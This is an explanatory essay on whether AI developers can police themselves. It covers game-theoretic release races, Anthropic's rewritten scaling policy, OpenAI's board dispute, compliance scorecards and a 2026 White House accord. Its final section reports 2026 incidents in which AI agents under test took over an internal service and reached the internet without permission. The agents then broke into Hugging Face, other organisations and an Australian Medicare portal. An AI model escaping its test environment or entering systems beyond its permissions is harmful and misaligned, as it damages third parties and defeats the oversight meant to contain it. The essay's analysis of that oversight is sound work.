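| Developer holds back | 8 | 3 |
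| Developer releases | 10 | 5 |

If the rival holds back, releasing earns 10 instead of 8, because the developer has the market to itself for a while. If the rival releases, releasing earns 5 instead of 3, because the developer keeps up. Releasing earns 2 more in both cases. The rival reasons the same way, so both release and earn 5 each, although they would have earned 8 each by holding back. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't solve it, because a developer that believes its rival's promise still earns more by releasing.

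An outside penalty solves this problem. With a penalty of 3 for early release, a developer whose rival holds back earns 7 by releasing and 8 by holding back. If the rival releases, the developer earns 2 by releasing and 3 by holding back. Any penalty above 2 makes holding back the better choice, provided that the enforcer catches every breach. If it catches only half of them, the penalty must exceed 4. When both developers hold back, neither is penalized and each earns 3 more than it did without the rule. A company can therefore sincerely ask for a law against something it is currently doing. Thomas notes that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for regulation.

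Good intentions may not be enough to prevent a hasty release. A developer that cared enough about the public might subtract something from its own payoff for releasing hastily, and if it subtracted more than 2, it would hold back whatever its rival did. But it would then earn 3 each round while a less careful rival earned 10, and it might eventually run out of customers and investors. If it foresaw this, it might decide it could do more good by staying in the race, and release for that reason.

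### If the developers meet again

Defenders of self-regulation can reply that developers release new models every few months and watch each other closely. Suppose each developer holds back as long as the other always has, and responds to a single breach by releasing early in every later round. Let *d* be the value a developer places on the next round relative to the present one, so that a payoff in the next round is worth 40% of the same payoff now if *d* = 0.4.

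A developer that keeps holding back earns 8 in every round, worth 8/(1 − *d*) in total. One that breaks the understanding earns 10 now and 5 in every later round, worth 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*). Holding back is at least as good when 8/(1 − *d*) ≥ 10 + 5*d*/(1 − *d*), which simplifies to *d* ≥ 0.4. By breaking the understanding, a developer gains 2 once but loses 3 in every later round, so even a fairly impatient company would hold back.

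This argument supports the defenders because it needs no law or regulator, but it assumes that rivals notice a breach. If they notice one round late, the cheat earns 10 twice, the condition becomes 8 ≥ 10 − 5*d*², and *d* must be at least 0.63. If they never notice, no amount of patience is enough. Outsiders can see a release, but they often can't tell that the developer shortened the tests before it.

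New entrants also weaken restraint. Suppose a developer values the next round at 70% of the present one, but each round there is an even chance that a newcomer will release anyway and end everyone's restraint. The developer then values the future benefits of holding back at only 35%, which is below the threshold needed to sustain restraint, so it may as well release now even if its existing rival has held back.

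The result is most fragile if developers believe that whoever gets ahead will stay ahead. If releasing alone were worth 30 instead of 10, *d* would have to be at least 0.88. An effective penalty would have to exceed 22, far more than in the original game. If the winner's lead were permanent, there would be no later round in which the loser could retaliate, so patience would make no difference.

### Losses larger than the company

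Even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to guard against the very largest harms, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a firm worth $100 billion has a new model with a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion in harm (again, illustrative figures), society's expected loss is $10 billion. The firm can lose at most $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $1 billion. Spending $4 billion on a precaution that removed the risk would, on average, leave society $6 billion better off but the firm's shareholders $3 billion worse off.

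Thomas therefore expects developers to discount the threat of lawsuits over a catastrophe, which would leave them "judgment-proof", or unable to pay. The largest developers are now worth far more than the firm in the example. Anthropic (2026) announced a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A firm of that size would have an expected loss of $9.65 billion, almost as much as society's. But if the possible harm were $10,000 billion, society's expected loss would rise to $100 billion and the firm's would hardly change. Most of such a valuation also rests on hopes of future profit, which a catastrophe would wipe out. Shareholders would suffer that loss, but victims would collect much less than $965 billion.

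Insurance could in principle make the firm pay for the risk in advance, which is why Weil wants to make it compulsory. But the available cover is small. Thomas reports that private nuclear insurers together offer policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. That is 0.05% of the harm in the example.

### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic is a good test of the theory because it was the first company to publish a safety framework, in September 2023, and did so partly to start what it called a "race to the top". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. The table compares version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026).

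| | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The main promise | A "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that keep the risk acceptable | A list of the company's own plans, and stricter recommendations for the whole industry: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| If security for a more capable model is not ready | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" (protection against theft by criminals and most other attackers) | Delay the most capable models while Anthropic has a significant lead, or until it matches competitors that all have strong safeguards |
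| If a competitor goes ahead without safeguards | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No commitment to delay, unless Anthropic has a significant lead |

Anthropic never promised to stop regardless of what other developers did, though many people thought it had. Williams and Freund trace the exception in the last row back to the first version of the policy, which allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened the exception to cover any developer about to pass a danger level without equivalent safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with strict safeguards and could lower them if competitors were lax. The main change in 2026 was that it now begins with looser safeguards for future models and will tighten them if competitors tighten theirs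 or if it is well ahead. It did not lower the safeguards already in place.

Anthropic's main reason for the change resembles the two-developer game. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it revised the pledge because of competition it expected, before a competitor had forced it to choose between pausing and falling behind.

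Anthropic also gave three practical reasons in its announcement. Its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND had said that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

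Thomas concludes that competition left Anthropic no choice. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic but wrote in his own name, gives a different account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He had pushed for the change for about a year and was glad of it, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. If Anthropic had declared that a model passed one of the higher danger levels, the old policy would have required a pause or slowdown that could have badly damaged the company. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models were below those levels, although he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls.

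His account is a strong argument against letting a company judge its own tests when failing them would hurt its business. Anthropic responded by removing most of the consequences of failing. It could instead have kept its promise to pause and let an outsider decide whether a model had passed the level. That would have reduced the same pressure, though it would not have solved the problem of competitors who did not pause.

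Karnofsky also denies that the present race is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a pause as an opportunity. In the example, the rival might get only 4 when both hold back, perhaps because it needs to release quickly to catch up. It would then prefer the 5 it gets when both release, so the threat of permanent early release wouldn't deter it, though a legal penalty above 6 still would. If Karnofsky is right about the rivals, the defenders' argument from repeated play fails and the case for binding rules becomes stronger. He accepts much of that conclusion. He wrote that regulators might take the new policy to mean "We can't leave this up to the companies", and that they would be right.

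Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but came to see it more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise the company would not keep. They also value that Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering some models it uses only internally, and a list of safety goals against which it will grade itself. They worry most that Anthropic has become more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have been a credible signal of danger, whereas a report that admitted high risk but defended the release would cause less alarm. They also fear that other companies will drop their own promises without adding the reports.

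Some of the new commitments depend on what competitors do, like the strategy in the repeated game. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model until its safeguards match its competitors', if it has strong evidence that all of them can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, so one careless competitor is enough to cancel the promise. Anthropic also concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether the condition applies, which is the problem of hidden breaches. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from July, kept the appendix containing these commitments.

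Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, according to its published version history (Anthropic, 2026). But outsiders can't rely on that freedom as they could on a promise to pause.

The old policy changed Anthropic's behavior. The company credits it with the filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, and Karnofsky doubts that Anthropic would have made its models as hard to misuse in this area without something like it. Anthropic put these safeguards in place at what it calls reasonable cost. The promise did not hold at the higher levels, where Karnofsky expected compliance to mean a pause that might last years. This fits the model well, because fear of embarrassment can act as a small penalty, which is enough only while a company gains little by breaking the rule.

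### OpenAI's board and the pressure of profit

OpenAI tried to protect its rules through its ownership structure. It began as a non-profit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than people) benefits all humanity. It later created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board stayed in charge. In November 2023 the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within days, and two directors who had voted to remove him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

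In May 2024, Toner and McCauley concluded in *The Economist* that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (*AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*). They wrote that if any company could have governed itself while developing advanced AI safely, it would have been OpenAI, but that the attempt had failed. They called on governments to build effective regulation at once.

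OpenAI's new board disputed the former board members' account. In *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, Kachwala (2024) reports the new board's reply. It said a review had found that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about the pace of development or about statements to investors and customers. It also said it had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact. But it agreed that AI needs effective regulation. Two days earlier, OpenAI had announced a new safety committee led by its own directors.

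Neither side is neutral, since Toner and McCauley had lost the dispute and the new board, which commissioned the review, was defending the chief executive it had kept. If the review is right, the dismissal was not a contest between safety and profit, so Altman's return is weak evidence that profit won. It is better evidence of the limits of the board's power, because the board had the formal authority to dismiss him, whatever its reasons, but could not make the decision last. But one failure does not show that every such structure must fail, especially if OpenAI's was badly designed.

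Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, find the same conflict at OpenAI and Anthropic. Each raises money from investors who want profit, then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much profit to give up. In a post of the same title for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, they accept the usual criticism that such guardians will do too little, since founders, investors and employees who own shares all press them to put profit first. They add that guardians may do too much, because they answer to nobody and gain nothing when the company does well. Such guardians may damage the mission as well as the investors. Fried and Reiter see this risk as an explanation for a "kill switch" at Anthropic, which lets a large enough majority of investors remove the guardians. Investors could use it to remove reckless guardians, but also guardians who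 insisted on an expensive pause.

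## Have AI companies kept their voluntary commitments?

The two-developer game predicts that companies will keep promises that are easy to fulfill and neglect those that would put them behind a rival. The eight commitments that companies made to the White House starting in July 2023 allow a rough test of this, because sixteen companies signed nearly the same text and Wang and colleagues later scored each company against it.

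### Eight commitments, thirty questions

The first seven companies to sign were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. When the Biden administration announced the commitments, it also said it was developing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation, according to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). The companies therefore had some reason to think binding rules might follow.

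The journalists O'Brien and Miller noted at the time that some commitments in the three-page White House document called for outside oversight without saying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The document also lacked criteria for judging whether companies had kept their commitments, so Wang and colleagues assessed sixteen companies on each of 30 yes-or-no indicators.

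Two of the researchers made each judgement separately, using only public evidence, and each had to give a source and a quotation. For indicators about a particular model, they assessed the company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 judgements, or 76%, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors. Two people answering at random would have agreed about half the time, so the 76% rate suggests that many judgements were open to interpretation. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording and uneven company documentation.

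| What the companies promised | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Have insiders and outside experts try to make models misbehave (red-teaming) | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect model weights from theft and leaks | 3 | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help people recognise AI-made audio and images | 4 | 92% |
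| Publish models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests | 7 | 64% |
| Study societal risks, and protect privacy and children | 4 | 55% |
| Use AI on society's greatest challenges | 3 | 35% |

Each indicator counts equally towards a company's total score, so public reporting makes up almost a quarter of the score and rewards for reporting flaws make up only a fifteenth. The average score was 53%, and would have been 49% if the eight commitments had been weighted equally.

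### How model-weight security got its score

A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so this commitment is directly relevant to the most serious risks. The researchers used three indicators to assess it: whether a company stores and works with its weights in a secure environment, whether it has a programme to detect threats from its own staff, and whether it limits access to people whose jobs require it.

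They credited Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir with a secure environment, Anthropic and Palantir with a programme against insider threats, and Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir with limits on access. That makes 11 yeses out of a possible 48, or 23%. Anthropic met two of the three indicators, so it scored 67% on this commitment.

The study's summary gives a lower and better-known figure of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero. The difference seems to come from Palantir, a data-analysis company. Without its three points, the total falls to 8 out of 48, or 17%, and 11 companies score zero. The study's detailed table includes those points, so 23% with 10 companies at zero is probably the better figure, though both results are poor.

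Anthropic's missing point was for limiting access to the weights, where the researchers found no public statement that met their criterion. This doesn't mean that anyone at Anthropic can copy its models.

### Who scored well

OpenAI came first with 83.3%, or 25 of the 30 indicators. Anthropic scored 80%, Google 76.7% and Microsoft 73.3%, while Amazon and Meta scored 66.7% each. These six were also the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of them founded in 2023. None of the other ten companies scored above 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

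Membership may have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply. But its members are also the large companies and leading developers, which had the most reason to build safety teams and document their work even without it. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight companies that signed that September, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply before they were scored. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its business practices fitted the commitments better.

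Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically received the four points, out of 30, for labelling such content. A company that made no such models and did nothing else would therefore have scored 13.3%, the same as Apple. The eight companies that the labelling commitment did apply to still averaged 84% on it, the best result for any commitment. Six of those eight sat on the steering committee of a group that develops technical standards for labelling, so in this case companies agreed on a common method and mostly used it.

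### When silence counts as failure

The study's main limitation is that it scored a company zero wherever it found no public evidence, although only the commitment on public reporting required companies to disclose anything. The 53% is therefore the share of indicators for which companies had published adequate evidence, and the share of promises they kept could be higher. Secrecy about security can also be legitimate, because a detailed description of a company's defences might help a thief. Wang and colleagues accept this, but point out that for each security indicator, at least one company had published adequate evidence, so others could probably disclose more without much risk.

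Eight of the sixteen companies scored zero on the commitment to reward people for reporting flaws. Their silence is harder to excuse here, because a company that offers such rewards wants outsiders to know about them.

Public reporting is the clearest test because a company that publishes nothing has broken the commitment. Companies averaged 64% on it. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps market them. Only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) got credit for reporting their safety evaluations. Under the commitment's text, reports should include these evaluations, except for details too dangerous to publish. That exception might cover the details of a biological weapons test, but it can hardly excuse so many companies for reporting no adequate evaluations of any kind.

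The scores can also be too generous, because the researchers gave credit for modest steps and didn't subtract points for conduct that worked against a commitment. Meta, for example, earned its point for protecting children by partnering with two child-protection organisations, although the researchers say that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Several companies had published accounts of how they met the commitments, but the researchers did not always accept these accounts. Meta counted its public releases about its models as information sharing, but Wang and colleagues gave points in that category only for sharing information that was not already public. Salesforce cited a programme that pays people who find security flaws, without saying whether the programme covered AI systems. The researchers preferred Anthropic's approach, a web page that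 lists each promise beside what the company has done about it. This format makes a company's claims easier to check, although they are still self-reported.

### Would they have done it anyway?

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior, because the company might already have been doing what it promised. The researchers scored each company only once and looked only at signatories. To measure the effect, they would also have needed scores from before July 2023 and from similar companies that had refused to sign. Few such companies existed, because almost every leading American developer had signed.

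The commitment most likely to have changed what companies did is the one to share information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the indicator for this, by agreeing to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The government founded the institute after both companies had signed the commitments, so they can't have had these agreements beforehand. But they may have agreed for reasons other than the commitments, such as getting free expert testing or a good relationship with a possible future regulator.

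The results only partly fit the prediction that companies keep the promises that cost them little. Describing a model's capabilities costs little and helps sell it, and every company did so. But the commitment to protect model weights scored lowest, even though companies have their own interest in preventing the theft of their most valuable asset. The most likely explanation is that companies do much of this work without disclosing it. If so, the scores reflect what companies disclose at least as much as what they spend on safety.

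### The Seoul promises

In May 2024, sixteen companies made a further set of promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at an international summit in Seoul. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments. The others included xAI, France's Mistral AI, South Korea's Samsung and Naver, and China's Zhipu. The Seoul text contains eight commitments grouped under three aims: better risk management, accountability for developing and deploying models safely, and transparency towards outsiders.

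The Seoul commitments went further than the White House ones in that each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and the company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below those thresholds.

It is easy to verify whether a company has published a framework. The promise to publish one probably helped spread the practice beyond Anthropic, though some signatories published theirs late.

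The promise to hold back a dangerous model is much harder to check, because each company judges its own models and can rewrite its framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause. A company can therefore weaken its framework without ever violating it.

Even the transparency promise has led to disputes. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until some weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company in an open letter of breaching the Seoul commitments. Google said it was honouring them. The two sides disagreed partly about whether an experimental release that the public could already use counted as a deployment, and no one was responsible for settling that question.

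### Scorecards since 2025

Other groups score developers against their own standards, so they can cover companies that never signed any commitments. The best-known example is the *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the Asilomar principles. The institute collects public documents and sends companies a questionnaire, and a panel of independent experts then grades each company on areas such as risk assessment, information sharing and preparation for existential risk.

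In the index's December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other five companies, including Meta and xAI, received a D or slightly lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to control systems more capable than people. After an earlier edition that year, a Google DeepMind spokesperson objected that the index did not take all of the company's safety work into account. The White House scores have the same problem, because they can miss work that a company has not disclosed. The institute also campaigns for much stricter control of AI, and a letter grade depends on the graders' standard. The ranking is more reliable than the grades, and it puts Anthropic, OpenAI and Google ahead of Meta, as Wang and colleagues did with a different method.

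The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Bommasani and Klyman from the White House study also work on, uses 100 indicators to measure only what companies disclose about the data and computing power behind a model, its capabilities and risks, and its use in society. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers revised the indicators in between, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but they don't support the hope that transparency would keep improving by itself.

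Scorecards can influence companies even without sanctions. An older index has rated technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights since 2015, and one study based on internal documents and interviews found that its scores gave campaigners simple, newsworthy material. This accountability is modest, since it works only on companies that care about bad publicity.

### What six companies signed in September 2026

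The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is the most recent large promise. President Trump signed it with Google's Sundar Pichai, Anthropic's Dario Amodei, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, xAI's Elon Musk and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed in 2023, are missing. The accord runs to a single page and, in the wording given by Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, describes four layers of controls and audits:

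1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
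4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

If a model in training tries to reach a server outside its test environment, as several did that summer, the controls should raise an alarm. The internal team should find out whether the alarm came in time and fix any gap. The external auditor should test whether such alarms work in general, and the board committee should see the auditor's report and insist on repairs. The National Law Review compares this arrangement to the controls that banks and other public companies already use. Those controls are based on the principle that managers should not be the only judges of their own work.

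But nothing in the four layers requires the company in the example to stop training, tell the government or delay the model's release. The accord also sets no consequences if the committee reads a bad report and does nothing. The National Law Review adds that the accord names no agency to supervise compliance, sets no penalty, and has no rules on who may be an auditor or how independent the auditor must be.

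In mid-September, Amodei had called for permanent evaluators embedded in the companies, and OpenAI's Sam Altman committed his company to the idea, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. The accord provides for an external auditor, but none of its four layers mentions outside experts stationed inside a company. An auditor who visits once a year to check documents would satisfy the text, whereas an embedded evaluator might see a problem while the company was still deciding what to do about it. Anthropic and OpenAI may still keep their September promises, but signing the accord did not commit the other four signatories to them.

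### The first deadlines

The accord itself set no dates. Those agreed at the meeting of 3 December cover all four layers.

| Layer | By 31 December 2026 | By 31 January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place |
| Internal team | Form the team | |
| External auditor | Hire the auditor | |
| Board committee | | "Will aim" to meet and review compliance |

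Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor as saying that the meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. It does in one respect, because it is possible to check whether a company hired an auditor by 31 December, but not whether its controls are "robust".

The dates commit the companies to less than they may seem to. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a White House statement that the companies will announce a "roadmap and timeline" for technical controls. A company could meet that deadline with a plan to finish the controls in 2029. The companies must also hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may start work without knowing what to audit against. The auditors might help make the standards stricter, but a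 company could also agree on an easy standard with an auditor who wants to keep the contract.

### Would the accord pass the study's own test?

Wang and colleagues concluded from their work on the 2023 commitments that future ones should be precise, targeted at what each company does, and publicly verifiable.

The accord is imprecise. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a commentator objects to the accord's verbs. The companies "believe" that each of them "should" implement the four layers, a statement no one can prove false. The word "will" appears only where they agree to meet regularly on standards. The commentator, whose team negotiated binding agreements for CFIUS, the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, also finds the accord less detailed than the 2023 commitments.

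The complaint about verbs is a little unfair. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a later passage about the controls and audits: "each of our companies are committed to doing this". That is a promise, though clumsily worded. The larger problem is that it is unclear what the companies promised to do. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist quoted in Nautilus, notes that the accord doesn't define "alignment" or "robust internal controls" or offer a way to measure them. The 2023 text was vague too, but researchers could turn it into indicators because it named specific measures, such as bounties for reporting flaws and programmes against insider threats.

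The accord is somewhat better targeted than the 2023 commitments, which included protecting model weights even for companies that barely developed models. The accord is for companies that train and deploy frontier models, and only six signed. Still, all six made the same promise, although Nvidia's main business is selling chips to the other five and their competitors. The accord doesn't cover what a chip supplier might do for safety, such as checking who its customers are.

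The accord adds most on verification, but it also falls furthest short there. In 2023 the companies promised security testing done partly by independent experts, but no regular outside check on their own controls. The accord provides for such a check but, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, doesn't require the companies to publish the results. Researchers could repeat the 2023 exercise next February by checking whether each company has a team, an auditor, a set of standards and a board committee. All six might score 100% without the public knowing whether any of the controls worked.

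Publishing every audit in full would be unwise, since a report on weak defences could help an attacker. A company could leave out the technical details and publish the auditor's name and terms, the tests performed, the number of serious faults found and the number not yet fixed. The accord neither requires nor forbids this, so a signatory could do it alone to show good faith.

### Supporters and critics

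Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", and called the accord "morally binding". Zuckerberg described it on social media as a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in each developer's technology. Both men have a stake in the accord, and a better argument for it is that it specifies who must check the controls but leaves the technical details open. The National Law Review suggests that a requirement to have effective controls and independent tests may stay useful longer than a rule on how to build a model. That approach addresses the pacing problem, and Congress could write it into a statute.

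According to the text itself, over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Gary Marcus, a psychologist and persistent critic of the AI industry, nevertheless read it as an agreement "not to be regulated". His reading goes beyond what the companies signed, but it is understandable because Trump said he saw no need for additional rules. By contrast, the Biden administration announced on the day of the first signing that it intended to seek legislation.

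Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord was "deeply unimpressive" because companies may define safety on their own terms and face no stated consequences if they fall short, according to Nautilus. She is right about the consequences, except that the FTC might treat a broken promise as deception. The CFIUS commentator adds that nothing in the accord changes the commercial incentive to keep advancing capabilities. In the two-developer game, the penalty for releasing early is still close to zero.

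The companies might reply that the accord gives each of them some assurance about its rivals, which a developer needs in order to hold back. That assurance requires them to learn about each other's breaches, but the accord sends each company's audit reports only to its own board. A developer would therefore know little more about its rivals' testing than before. The companies could address this by agreeing to share their auditors' findings at the regular meetings on standards, within the limits of antitrust law.

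The government may provide a public check. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the Super Intelligence Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Counted from its creation on 4 October, that period ends on 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's last deadline. The report could state which companies met which deadlines and what their auditors found, but the accord does not require companies to hand over the audits.

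## What did the incidents of 2026 show about companies policing themselves?

Scorecards mostly measure what companies publish about their safety work, but a series of incidents in 2026 tested the work itself. AI agents that companies were training or testing entered other organisations' computer systems, and each company had to notice, stop the activity and decide whom to tell. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), no US law required OpenAI to disclose such incidents. Its conduct is therefore fairly direct evidence of what a developer does when disclosure is voluntary.

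The table compares the three best-documented cases. Dates for the Medicare case are in Australian time.

| | Hugging Face (OpenAI) | Three organisations (Anthropic) | Medicare portal (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models gained access | 11–13 July | From April | 19 June |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Company recognised its models' part | 20 July | 24 July | By 12 August |
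| Company told those affected | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | 30 July from Anthropic | Late September from Australia's prime minister |
| From access to recognition | 9 days | At least 12 weeks for the earliest | Up to 54 days |
| From recognition to notice | Same day | 3 days | At least 29 days |

### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

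In its 26 August technical report, OpenAI dated the first warning to late May, when an internal team saw signs that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to a test of hacking ability and advised that the test could continue. After another alert on 5 July, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. OpenAI took the service offline, warned the software's maker the next day, and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. On 11 July agents broke into Hugging Face.

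OpenAI therefore had three warnings in the seven weeks before the breach. It conceded that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some early signals. It also wrote that in early July the leaders in charge of incidents had not understood the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

Nothing in this account shows that anyone continued the tests for commercial reasons. The staff may have misjudged behavior that was new to them. But the decision of 27 June was entirely up to OpenAI employees.

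Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had connected it with OpenAI. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring detected agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. While investigating, its staff found Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible because Hugging Face had already revoked those credentials.

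Hugging Face was faster, but OpenAI's own alert would probably have led OpenAI to the breach even if Hugging Face had said nothing. OpenAI disclosed the breach publicly on 21 July. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model mainly responsible, and of models derived from it.

### An outside investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI also let outsiders examine what the agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 of them had joined the attack. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety group. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and twice invited them back, extending their planned two days on its premises to six. METR accepted about $400,000 in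 computing credits but no payment, as is its usual practice.

OpenAI set the limits of the inquiry. It chose the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the May warning and the later attack on its own infrastructure. The investigators studied the agents' behavior but not OpenAI's own investigation or planned repairs. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information except the general terms of the work. The investigators stated that, except where they noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

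Democratic congressman Greg Casar wrote to OpenAI that he was "deeply concerned about the limited scope". Wildeford, who elsewhere defends voluntary commitments as a first step, told Nolan that OpenAI's terms had made a genuinely independent investigation impossible. He compared the investigation to a plane crash inquiry in which the wreckage was already gone and the investigators had a few days to read thousands of pages of logs. David Krueger, who teaches AI at the University of Montreal, objected that METR depends on OpenAI's goodwill for its access.

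The investigators partly concede Krueger's point in a footnote. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and this affected their judgement calls on drafting and redaction, although they stand by their findings. Few auditors admit this, and the admission supports Krueger's argument better than a critic's suspicion would. According to The Decoder, METR wants future inquiries to look for root causes and assess whether a developer's fixes would work, which it accepts could take weeks or months.

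### Anthropic searches its records

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It wrote that it stopped all its cyber evaluations that day, when it saw that its model Claude might have reached the internet, and that it had identified three incidents by the next day. It sent notices to the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. It told the public on 30 July.

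Once Anthropic looked for incidents, it acted quickly and apparently without outside pressure. But the earliest incident dated from April, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. The July search took only about a day, and Anthropic could have found that incident months earlier if it had searched sooner. It searched only after a competitor's embarrassment showed there might be something to find.

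The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, records that Anthropic responded by temporarily halting training, strengthening its security and reorganising. On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had also broken into another company during a test. Irregular, the security contractor that partnered with Anthropic on its evaluations, was also running Meta's test.

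### Twenty-nine days before an email

OpenAI took longest to notify the agency that runs Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. On 19 June an agent researching medical spending entered a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

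OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of past AI agent activity. On 10 September it emailed an inbox that the agency, Services Australia, keeps for security tips from the public, saying it had found no evidence that the AI agent had seen patients' records. Agency staff first noticed the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the incident nine days after the email arrived. The government was responsible for that part of the delay, but OpenAI had already kept the information to itself for at least four weeks.

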